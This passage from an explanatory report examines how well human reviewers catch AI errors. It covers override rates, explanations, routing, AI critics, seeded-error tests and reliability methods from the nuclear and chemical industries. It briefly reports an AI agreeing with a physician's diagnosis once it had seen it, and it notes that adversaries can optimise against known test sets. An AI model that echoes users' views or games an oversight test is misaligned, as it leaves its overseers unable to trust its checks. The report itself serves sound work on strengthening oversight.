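In this study, a score counts as wrong if it differs from the recalculated score, which could itself be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger. Many of the differences were small. The workers may also have acted on something worrying they heard on the phone, without noticing that the score was wrong. That would protect children equally well, but it depends on the call containing the right information.

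### Whether reviewers can afford to disagree

A reviewer who recognises an error still has to act on it. The AI Act will require deployers to give overseers the necessary authority, but that authority has little effect if overriding the system brings extra work, awkward questions or blame.

Allegheny County made it harder for workers to override high risk scores than low ones. When the algorithm rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. Workers could investigate a low-scoring case without approval.

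Even so, they and their supervisors overrode this label in 34% of the cases that had it, and didn't investigate them. When the label was there by mistake, they overrode it 43% of the time. So a requirement for approval doesn't necessarily stop people from disagreeing.

The difference between the two rates is fairly small, though. Workers also dropped many cases that the algorithm had labelled correctly by its own standard. Counting each of those as a wrongful override would make the review look terrible, which would be unfair because the score covers only one of the things workers have to consider. They also have to consider the content of the call, any recent investigation and the county's limited resources. Disagreement with the score doesn't settle whether a decision was wrong, so an assessor has to define a wrong decision by its effect on the child.

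Workers corrected scores that were too low much more clearly than scores that were too high. Among the overestimated cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw a marked difference only in the highest range. Fear of blame could be one reason, since a worker who drops a case will be blamed far more if the child is later harmed than one who orders an unnecessary visit. The study didn't test this. The risk of a malpractice suit could instead lead doctors to accept the AI's answer.

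Making disagreement easier doesn't always improve the result. When Beck and colleagues made corrections more work, their participants let more errors through but also spoiled fewer correct figures. The benefits office faces the same choice over its rule that caseworkers must explain each rejection in writing. These rates are invented, with 80 wrong refusals per 1,000 drafts:

| | Written reasons required | No reasons required |
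|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 40% | 60% |
| Correct refusals overturned | 1% | 4% |
| Wrong refusals that go out | 48 | 32 |
| Wrong payments | 9 | 37 |
| All errors | 57 | 69 |

Dropping the rule leads to more errors in total but a third fewer wrong refusals. If a wrong refusal is at least twice as harmful as a wrong payment, the office should drop the rule.

An assessor can check whether reviewers have authority in practice by asking for cases in which a reviewer rejected an output and finding out what happened next. A manager may have reinstated some of the outputs or spoken to the reviewer about them. If nobody can produce such a case, either reviewers never disagree with the outputs or the office doesn't record it when they do.

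### Corrections that depend on the wrong things

Even when corrections reduce total errors, they can do so unevenly across groups. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people predicted defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. Participants were less accurate than the score even though they could see it, and they were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the score's. Using the score also led them to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

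The participants were online workers, and professionals might behave differently. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. In their own data from Allegheny County, however, child welfare workers were about equally willing to follow the algorithm for black and white children, and introducing it did not clearly widen or narrow the racial gap in investigations.

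An average can hide this kind of harm. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases for each of two equally large groups. For one group, reviewers catch 60% of the errors and spoil 2% of the correct outputs, which lowers the error rate to 5.8%. For the other, they catch 40% and spoil 6%, which raises it to 11.4%. The review looks successful because the overall rate falls from 10% to 8.6%, but it makes errors more common for half of the people. An organisation that can lawfully record the relevant characteristics should calculate c and f for each group.

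Reviewers' beliefs about an output's origin can also affect their corrections. Goulas and colleagues (2026) found that experts corrected identical grading advice differently when it carried an AI label. A school that tested its examiners on advice supposedly written by colleagues could therefore get the wrong values for c and f.

### How to read an override rate

Most organisations know how often their reviewers change or reject an output, and some present a low figure as a sign that the AI works well. Critics may take the same figure as proof of rubber-stamping. It supports neither conclusion by itself, because it mixes corrected errors with spoiled outputs:

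override rate = ec + (1 − e)f

In each of these invented cases, reviewers change 30 of 1,000 outputs, an override rate of 3%:

| | Wrong outputs before review | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, good review | 30 | 27 | 3 | 6 |
| Poor AI, poor review | 80 | 24 | 6 | 62 |
| Very good AI, harmful review | 10 | 3 | 27 | 34 |

A high override rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. Reviewers who override a third of outputs may be correcting a bad system or introducing errors into a good one's results. Setting a target for the rate would make the problem worse, because reviewers could meet it most quickly by changing outputs without checking them.

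To tell these cases apart, someone has to check which decisions were right, including those reviewers left unchanged. The benefits office changes 45 of its 1,500 drafts a month. Suppose specialists re-decide all 45 from the original documents, without knowing what the tool or the caseworker decided, and find that 30 changes were right and 15 were wrong. They then re-decide a random 200 of the 1,455 drafts that caseworkers approved and find 12 wrong refusals, a rate of 6%, or about 87 a month across all approved drafts.

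The office can now estimate every term in the formula. The tool makes about 117 wrong refusals a month (30 + 87), so e is 7.8%. Caseworkers catch 30 of them, so c is about 26%, and they wrongly overturn 15 of the 1,383 correct refusals, so f is about 1.1%. Caseworkers therefore spend 120 hours a month to reduce the number of errors by about 15, to about 102 (87 wrong refusals and 15 wrong payments). This estimate is rough because the sample contained only 12 wrong refusals, so caseworkers could be missing anywhere from about 50 to 150 a month. Re-deciding another few hundred approved drafts would narrow that range far more than collecting another year of override rates.

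## Choosing changes that help reviewers catch more errors

When reviewers miss most errors, as the caseworkers in the benefits office do, the organisation can change what they see, how they decide or which cases reach them. It can also make the outcome depend less on their review. The best-supported change is to show reviewers the source evidence for an output, in a form they can check faster than they could do the task themselves. General warnings achieve little, and the evidence is now mixed on having reviewers judge a case before they see the output.

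### Warnings and nudges

A warning is the easiest change to make, since it takes one sentence on the screen. But reviewers can't tell from it which outputs to suspect, so they may override more correct outputs as well as catch more errors.

An online experiment with 400 people, summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), gave participants AI advice on logic questions and on estimating numbers from images. It tested three changes to the advice: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words with the highest model uncertainty, and implying the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task. But they generally didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the AI, and in some conditions people became more confident after a poor decision. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also reports that disclaimers were ineffective,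 but its evidence is thin because its 52 respondents rated their own reactions and nobody checked whether they had read the disclaimer.

Qazi and colleagues tested nudges, which are prompts that appear while the reviewer is deciding, in their later trial with trained physicians. An average score for diagnostic reasoning wouldn't show whether the nudges helped physicians spot wrong advice or just made them reject more advice, whether it was right or wrong.

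A specific prompt will probably help reviewers more than a general one because it shows them where to look. The benefits office could target the tool's most common error by showing "Is this a monthly wage or a single payment?" beside the income figure whenever the file contains only one payslip. Caseworkers would probably stop reading the prompt if it appeared on every draft.

### Explanations

An explanation is meant to help the reviewer follow the AI's reasoning and find any flaws in it, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

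*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 clinicians in 13 American states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline. Explanations that highlighted which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to recover the loss. The highlighting shows where the model found its evidence, but the clinician still has to work out whether that evidence supports the diagnosis.

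Visual explanations may add little even when the AI's predictions help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a visual explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

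Written explanations from language models may work differently. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases.

| What radiologists saw | AI diagnoses that were right | Wrong AI diagnoses that radiologists followed | Accuracy compared with no AI |
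|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the AI's errors. Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the reasoning. The extra accuracy with step-by-step reasoning may have come from a model that was right more often and from radiologists who accepted more of its correct answers. When the researchers limited the analysis to cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning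 was no longer significant, although this restriction also removed the cases where AI support made a larger difference.

A hospital could reasonably choose step-by-step reasoning for its effect on accuracy, but the trial doesn't justify entering a higher catch rate in a risk assessment. The result for ranked lists is more useful as a warning. A list of five diagnoses looks complete, which may discourage radiologists from thinking of a sixth.

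### Evidence that is quick to check

Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy relative to doing the task alone, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) turns this into a rule for designers: "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance." This rule is hard to meet because accepting an output usually takes one click, but an interface can come closer to meeting it.

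*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study in which people checked facts in AI answers with the help of another AI. Showing them the assistant's verdict, confidence and explanation led them to over-rely on it, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

The most detailed test comes from court work. In Los Angeles, companies that buy unpaid debts ask the court to rule in their favour when the debtor doesn't respond. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that works in four steps:

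1. It finds the pages relevant to a requirement.
2. A language model picks out the quotes and tables that bear on it.
3. Software looks for each quote in the original file and discards any that it can't find.
4. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" on the basis of the remaining quotes, and the reviewer sees them with a link to the page.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Students who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. On six of the seven requirements, they did slightly better than the assistant alone. This is encouraging because people with AI often do worse than the AI alone, but the differences could be due to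 chance.

The assistant helped students most when they had to search many pages for one fact. Accuracy on the balance of the debt rose from 86% to 95%, because looking at a quoted line is much quicker than finding it. Accuracy hardly changed when students only had to compare amounts in two known documents.

Quotes show what the AI found, so they are less useful for noticing what it missed. In the benefits office, showing the relevant line of the payslip beside each draft would help caseworkers catch the nine misread incomes, but not the five overlooked documents. For those, the screen could list everything the applicant sent and mark the documents the tool didn't use.

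Citations can also lead reviewers to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with AI advice. When the physician was wrong and the AI was right, physicians switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time if it came with a supporting citation and 34% of the time if it didn't. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, they resisted the bad advice 35% of the time with a citation and 92% of the time without one. The study appears to compare different answers rather than randomised groups, so other differences between the questions could explain part of these gaps.

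Overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, since the AI corrected physicians more often than it misled them. But physicians caught a smaller share of the AI's errors when it gave a supporting citation. A source can support a statement and still be outdated or concern a different kind of patient. The court assistant partly avoids this problem because its quotes come from the file the reviewer has to judge.

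### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The usual form of cognitive forcing, in which reviewers answer first, gives them two answers to compare instead of one to adjust.

Early laboratory evidence was promising. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with only explaining the AI's recommendations. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. However, people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes.

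Newer trials with physicians are less favourable to answering first. In the heart-sound study, it didn't improve accuracy. Bihorac also describes a trial by Everett and colleagues, in which 70 American physicians worked through written cases. Their reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, which was not a significant difference. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with the AI in either order than with conventional resources, so the trial is evidence for using the AI but not for a particular order.

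An exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from the same trial showed that the AI's answer can depend on the physician's. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already seen them, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. A physician who types in a diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get agreement that means very little. Bihorac suggests that the physician and the AI should each record an impression before seeing the other's.

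Cognitive forcing can also fail because reviewers can abandon their first answer or record one without much thought. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for literature reviews, concludes that mandatory checkpoints don't guarantee that people verify anything, though its data are self-reported. An organisation could deal with abandoned answers by sending every disagreement to a second person, so that the first reviewer can't resolve it by giving in.

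The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes, because the reviewer has to do the whole task, and the benefits office already has too few hours for proper checks. Schlicker and colleagues point out that independent assessments may help doctors keep their skills, which could justify judging first on a sample of cases even if it doesn't raise the catch rate.

### A second reader

Adding another person should help if the two make different mistakes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had members of the public answer difficult questions without AI. Individuals got 43.5% right on average, while a majority vote among several people got 49.9%.

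The rule for combining reviewers' answers matters as much as the number of reviewers. Since a majority vote can do worse than one person at finding rare errors, an organisation might let either of two reviewers stop an output. This catches more errors, but it also increases wrongful overrides, because either reviewer can stop a correct output.

Suppose the benefits office has a second caseworker read every draft. The second performs as well as the first, either of them can reject a draft, and their mistakes are unrelated:

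| Each month | One reader | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that go out | 87 | 64 |
| Wrong payments | 15 | 30 |
| All errors | 102 | 94 |
| Caseworker hours | 120 | 240 |

That is a small reduction in errors for twice the hours, and the actual reduction would probably be smaller because two caseworkers who read the same misleading summary tend to miss the same things. If the office split the existing 120 hours between two readers, each would have less than two and a half minutes per draft.

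Having a specialist re-decide only the drafts that caseworkers reject would take much less time. With one reader, caseworkers reject 45 drafts a month, so the specialist would need nine hours a month at 12 minutes per draft. This would remove most of the wrong payments, but it wouldn't catch any more wrong refusals.

### Sending only some cases to people

Routing means that reviewers see only selected outputs and have more time for each. The AI's confidence, a number for how likely its answer is to be right, often decides which ones. As *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out in a paper on public services, oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent they are. The overall catch rate can't exceed the share of errors that reach them:

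overall catch rate = share of errors sent to reviewers × catch rate on those errors

Suppose the benefits office sends caseworkers only the 300 drafts with the lowest confidence, which gives them 24 minutes per draft, and they catch 80% of the errors they see. If those 300 drafts contain 60% of all the wrong refusals, the overall catch rate is 48%, nearly double the current 26%. But if the tool is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, the 300 drafts contain only 20% of the wrong refusals. The catch rate falls to 16%, and nobody reviews the other 80% of the wrong refusals.

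The second outcome is a realistic worry. When a tool mistakes a single payment for a monthly wage, its confidence may not drop, because the number and the document are both clear.

Xu and colleagues tested routing on 952 questions. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of them, and the best routing rule raised this to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. The AI's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, and in the tasks about detecting deception it separated them no better than chance. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so they also had little to add. However, these people were not experts, and Jain and colleagues found that routing by confidence beat both people alone and AI alone at checking facts.

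The same study shows why extra help for reviewers may not fix the problem. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people who saw its two likeliest answers became 17.4 points more accurate when the AI was right, but only 5.3 points more accurate when it was wrong, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant.

An organisation can also route cases by stakes, for instance by having a person review every refusal that would end a family's only income. This doesn't depend on the AI recognising its own mistakes, though reviewers still won't catch errors in the remaining cases. With either method, reviewers should also get a random sample of the cases that routing would have skipped. Without it, the organisation can't estimate how many errors it is missing among the AI's high-confidence answers.

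### AI critics

An AI critic looks for errors in another AI's output and lists them for a person to review. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early example trained at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug, which gave the researchers known errors to count. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

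The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. This division of work is sensible because the critic raises the catch rate and the person filters out its false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic objected, a second person read its critique and agreed in 24% of cases that there was a serious problem. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. But the code samples were short, and the inserted bugs differed from the mistakes models make naturally.

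Current models are much more capable, but they still miss many errors. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes by AI agents in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* All 90 had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, but stricter criteria showed that 55 were wrong. At the highest effort setting tested, the largest model, Opus 5.5, wrongly accepted 25 of the 55 and rejected 2 of the 35 correct changes, at a cost of about 12 cents per review. At the lowest setting, it accepted 37 of the wrong changes, and in 18 of the 90 reviews it approved the change without reasoning first.

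The 55% catch rate may be an underestimate. For 32 of the wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some of the apparent misses could have been correct decisions. Shen and colleagues still conclude that no setting was a strong safeguard.

An AI critic is less useful if it misses the same errors as the AI it checks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a critic given only the code may repeat the misunderstanding of what the code should do if it comes from the same family as the model that wrote it. A separate statement of the requirements gives the critic something to compare the code with.

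In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using different models. Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a reviewer model from another company therefore doesn't ensure that its errors are independent of the first model's.

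In debate, a related method, AI models argue for competing answers and a person decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a large improvement, but the judges were still wrong in more than 40% of cases.

A critic that finds nothing can also make people less careful, as seems to have happened to the mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' study when the AI left a cancer unmarked. An organisation that introduces a critic should therefore test its reviewers on some errors that the critic misses.

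### Making rejection as easy as approval

None of these changes helps a reviewer who recognises an error but would face too much work or risk by rejecting the output. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool flagged it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's verdict could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and the doctor may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

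The benefits office creates a milder version of this problem by asking for written reasons only when caseworkers reject a draft. Dropping the requirement would probably increase both catches and wrongful overrides, as in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Having a specialist re-decide rejected drafts would address both problems. A caseworker with a vague suspicion could pass the draft on without proving anything, and the specialist would restore most of the correct refusals. This would take more specialist time as rejections increase, and it would fail if managers started counting rejections against caseworkers.

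### Measures that depend less on attention

Some measures limit the harm even when the reviewer notices nothing.

Narrower permissions prevent some errors whatever the user approves. For example, a coding agent without access to the live database can't delete it. But the agent also can't do legitimate work there, so users will be tempted to widen its access. It can also still make any mistake its remaining permissions allow.

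**Reversible actions.** An agent can move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them. This requires little more than extra storage, but it only helps if someone notices the mistake before the 30 days are up. The approach doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as disclosing a confidential email.

**Delays.** The benefits office could send each applicant the income figure that the tool used and wait ten days before refusing the claim. Applicants know their own income and have a strong reason to check the tool's figure, so they would review it better than a caseworker with five minutes. But people who are ill or don't open official letters would get no protection, and the final decision would take longer.

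**Automatic tests.** Software can check every output without getting tired, but only against the conditions someone wrote into the test. Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 AI-written code changes that had passed a widely used set of tests. A stricter set rejected 18.6% of them. Tests can also be too strict and reject good work over unimportant differences from the official solution.

Few experiments have compared these measures with human review, but an assessor can often verify them directly. For example, the assessor can check that a block works by trying to delete a database with the agent's own account, which is much easier than estimating how often a tired user would have refused. If neither these measures nor better review reduces the risk enough, the organisation would decide without the algorithm under Green's institutional approach.

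### Matching the change to the cause

| Cause of missed errors | Changes that address it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to the AI | Source evidence beside the output | Fairly good when reviewers have to find facts in documents; citations can also make wrong advice more convincing |
| | Judging first | Mixed: good early laboratory results, no clear benefit in newer trials with physicians |
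| | General warnings | Weak: less over-reliance in some tests, but little improvement in telling right from wrong |
| Lack of knowledge | AI critics | Good evidence that they find errors people miss; they also miss many and raise false alarms |
| | Step-by-step explanations | One good trial shows better diagnoses, but not a higher catch rate than a bare answer |
| | A second reader | Moderate for combining independent answers; weaker when both readers see the same AI output |
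| Lack of time | Quotes linked to the source | Good in one trial, which found faster and more accurate review |
| | Sending only some cases to people | Mixed; fails when the AI is confidently wrong |
| | Automatic tests | Strong for the exact conditions tested, none for anything else |
| Lack of authority | Equal effort to approve and reject, with a specialist re-deciding rejections | Thin: one experiment on the effort of correcting, none on the combination |
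| Any of these | Narrower permissions, reversible actions, delays | Few experiments, but an organisation can test directly whether a block or an undo function works |

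## Deciding how much risk reduction to credit

An organisation that has improved its review step still has to decide how much credit to give it, meaning how much risk reduction to attribute to it in the assessment. An assessor can express credit as a factor by dividing the number of errors before review by the number after it. If reviewers don't spoil any correct outputs, a catch rate of 50% gives a factor of 2 and a catch rate of 90% gives a factor of 10. A factor of 1 means no credit, which is the right figure for a review step that nobody has tested.

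### How the nuclear industry scores a checker

For more than forty years, nuclear engineers have estimated how likely human checks are to fail. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out for the US nuclear regulator in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. An analyst splits a job into small steps, such as turning a switch or reading a gauge, gives each step a probability of error, and combines the probabilities in a tree. The analyst treats a check by another person as one more step with its own probability of failure.

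The handbook's final edition, published in 1983, estimates that a person who routinely checks someone else's work misses 10% of errors with a written procedure and 20% without one. A checker who has to do something active, such as take a separate measurement, misses 1%. A second checker on a routine task misses 50%, and the handbook gives no credit for a third. These values are typically uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, so the 10% could be anything from 2% to 50%.

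A checker who takes a measurement therefore gets ten times as much credit as one who follows a written list. That ratio is probably more useful for assessing AI than the values themselves, because it gives checkers more credit for getting their own evidence.

### What chemical plants allow for an operator

Chemical companies use a simpler method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst estimates how often something will go wrong, then multiplies that frequency by each independent safeguard's probability of failure. Suppose a faulty level controller would overfill a tank once every ten years, and an alarm tells an operator to close a valve. Analysts commonly assume that an alarm with an operator's response fails one time in ten, the figure given in The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*. The tank would then overflow once every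 100 years, so the analyst credits the alarm and response with reducing the risk by a factor of 10.

To earn that credit, the response must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable, according to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*. The same paper says the probability of failure depends partly on the operator's training and time to respond. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) adds that the operator must be physically able to act, and that operators almost always have other tasks under way when an alarm sounds.

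Independence is the condition most relevant to AI. If the plant control system that caused the overfilling also runs the alarm, the same fault could disable the alarm. The analyst then has to examine whether to credit the alarm with any risk reduction.

*Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes an assessment method that Stack and Delanoy developed at Dow Chemical because safety teams often struggled to tell whether they were giving operators the right credit. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) compares several ways to validate an operator's response, including expert judgement based on frequent practice in troubleshooting.

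### Why those figures don't fit AI output

The checker in THERP typically compares a valve or a switch with a procedure that states the correct position. The operator in LOPA hears an alarm, so somebody has already detected the problem and decided what to do about it. A wrong AI output comes with no alarm and often looks correct, so the reviewer has to notice the problem first, perhaps after approving a hundred outputs that were fine.

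Reviewers can fail far more often than an assessment assumes. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command, while layer of protection analysis (LOPA) commonly assumes a 10% failure rate. Using the 10% rate for those testers would have understated the number of dangerous commands that got through by a factor of more than eight.

LOPA's conditions apply to human review much better than its numbers do. The benefits office's tool also writes the summary of each case, so it resembles a control system that causes a fault and runs the alarm for it. Under LOPA's independence condition, review by a caseworker who reads only the summary would get no credit as a safeguard against misread incomes. The office would also fail the time condition, because its caseworkers don't have enough time to check cases properly.

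### From 60 seeded errors to a credit

An organisation can plant errors and measure what share its own reviewers catch. The software must then withdraw any planted error that a reviewer approves before it takes effect.

Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 seeded errors. The catch rate is 80%, so a fifth of the errors remain and the factor is 5. But 60 is a small sample, and the same reviewers might catch 44 or 51 of the next 60. The Wilson interval gives a range of catch rates that fit the result. If p is the observed catch rate and n the number of seeded errors, the ends of the range are:

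(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p at 0.8 and n at 60, the interval is (0.832 ± 0.106) ÷ 1.064, or about 68% to 88%. If many organisations ran such tests and calculated the interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true catch rate.

At the lower end, 32% of the errors remain, so review reduces them by a factor of about 3. At the upper end, the factor is more than 8. The lower end is the cautious choice because an organisation that gives too much credit leaves people exposed to harm that it has dismissed in its assessment, while giving too little only means paying for some extra precautions.

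A larger test with the same catch rate earns more credit:

| Seeded errors caught | Lower end of the interval | Cautious factor |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% | 2 |
| 48 of 60 | 68% | 3 |
| 240 of 300 | 75% | 4 |

A perfect score on a short test justifies only limited credit. If reviewers catch ten out of ten, the lower end of the confidence interval for their catch rate is 72%, which supports a risk reduction factor of about 3.6. They would have to catch 35 out of 35 to support the factor of 10 that LOPA commonly allows an operator.

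The formula also assumes the 60 results are independent, which they may not be. If six reviewers get ten seeded errors each, five of them could catch nine each while the sixth catches three. The total would still be 48, but applicants whose letters go to the sixth reviewer would have far less protection than average. An assessor should therefore ask for results by reviewer, even though ten errors each are too few to rank the reviewers fairly.

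### What the test leaves out

Seeded errors may be easier to catch than the AI's own. Someone who plants errors at random puts as many in easy cases as in hard ones, but the AI makes most of its mistakes in the hard ones, where reviewers struggle too. Suppose that half of a tool's cases are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | 2% | 18% | 10% |
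| Reviewer misses an error | 10% | 50% | 30% |

An AI might err on 2% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones, while its reviewer misses 10% of errors in easy cases and 50% in hard ones. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the AI's overall error rate is 10%, and a test with seeded errors spread evenly across them would find that the reviewer misses 30%. An assessor who multiplied these rates would expect 3% of outputs to be wrong after review. The actual figure is 4.6%, the average of 0.2% for easy cases (2% × 10%) and 9% for hard ones (18% × 50%). The reviewer misses 46% of the AI's own errors, even without deferring to the AI, because most of those errors are in the hard cases.

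*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for AI that writes, defends and tests software, proposes measuring this problem with a "coincident-failure ratio". This is the share of the AI's own errors that a reviewer misses, divided by the share of independently seeded errors that the same reviewer misses. A ratio of 1 means the two kinds of error are equally hard to catch. In the example, the ratio is 46 ÷ 30, or about 1.5.

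The ratio could be much higher. The benefits office's caseworkers caught only about 26% of the tool's wrong refusals, so they missed about 74%. If they had caught 48 of 60 seeded errors, they would have missed 20% of those, and the ratio would be 3.7. Based on the seeded test, review would appear to cut wrong refusals by a factor of 5, or 3 on the cautious reading, when the real factor was below 1.4.

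To reduce the gap, the organisation can seed errors that the AI made in earlier cases, in the same proportions by type. It also needs to change the set regularly. Ghanem warns that an adversary who learns which errors are in a test set can optimise against it. Reviewers who recognise an old seeded error will also make the result look better than it should.

The catch rate also doesn't count the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and reviewers with the cautious catch rate of 68% also wrongly override 2% of the correct outputs, the factor falls from 3 to about 1.4. The organisation therefore needs to use the same test to measure how often its reviewers override correct outputs.

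Finally, people may read more carefully when they know they are being tested. It is fair to tell reviewers that seeded errors exist, but they shouldn't be able to tell which outputs contain them or when a test is running. There must also be few enough that errors don't become noticeably more common, since people find rare errors harder to spot. If a tool makes 15 errors in 1,500 drafts a month, adding 60 in one month would make errors five times as common. Adding five a month would disturb the work much less, though it would take a year to reach 60.

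### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

Assessors can easily give too much credit for a second reviewer, because the second reviewer would often miss the same errors as the first. If each reviewer missed 20% of errors and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), reducing undetected errors by a factor of 25 compared with no review.

THERP handles this with five levels of dependence. If k is the probability that the second person would fail under independence, each level gives a higher probability of failure once the first person has failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the formulas. With k at 20%, they give these results:

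| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | Both miss an error | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% | 4% | 25 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 24% | 4.8% | 21 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 31% | 6.3% | 16 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 60% | 12% | 8 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% | 5 |

If the two reviewers' errors are highly dependent, adding the second reviewer raises the risk reduction factor from 5 to about 8. That is a third of what the assessor would have claimed by assuming the errors were independent.

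Yang and Park point out that the handbook assigned the dependence levels in these formulas without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Each formula is a weighted average of two cases, independence and certain failure, with certain failure weighted 5% at low dependence, 14% at moderate and 50% at high. Yang and Park began estimating new values using student operators in a nuclear plant simulator. Their estimates of the weight on certain failure for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, all above the moderate level.

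Those estimates are very rough. Each pair was observed in only 12 to 16 trials, and in every listed pair both actions had failed together at least once, which favours high values. The estimates also describe two actions by the same operator in a simulator, so an assessor can't tell from them which level fits two people reading an AI's letters.

The reason the first reviewer missed the error is a better guide. SPAR-H is a later method that borrows THERP's approach, and in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) argue that dependence between larger pieces of work comes from a shared, mistaken understanding of the situation. If the first caseworker knew the income was wrong but clicked the wrong button, the second is no more likely than usual to miss the error. If the tool's summary misled the first caseworker, it will probably mislead the second as well.

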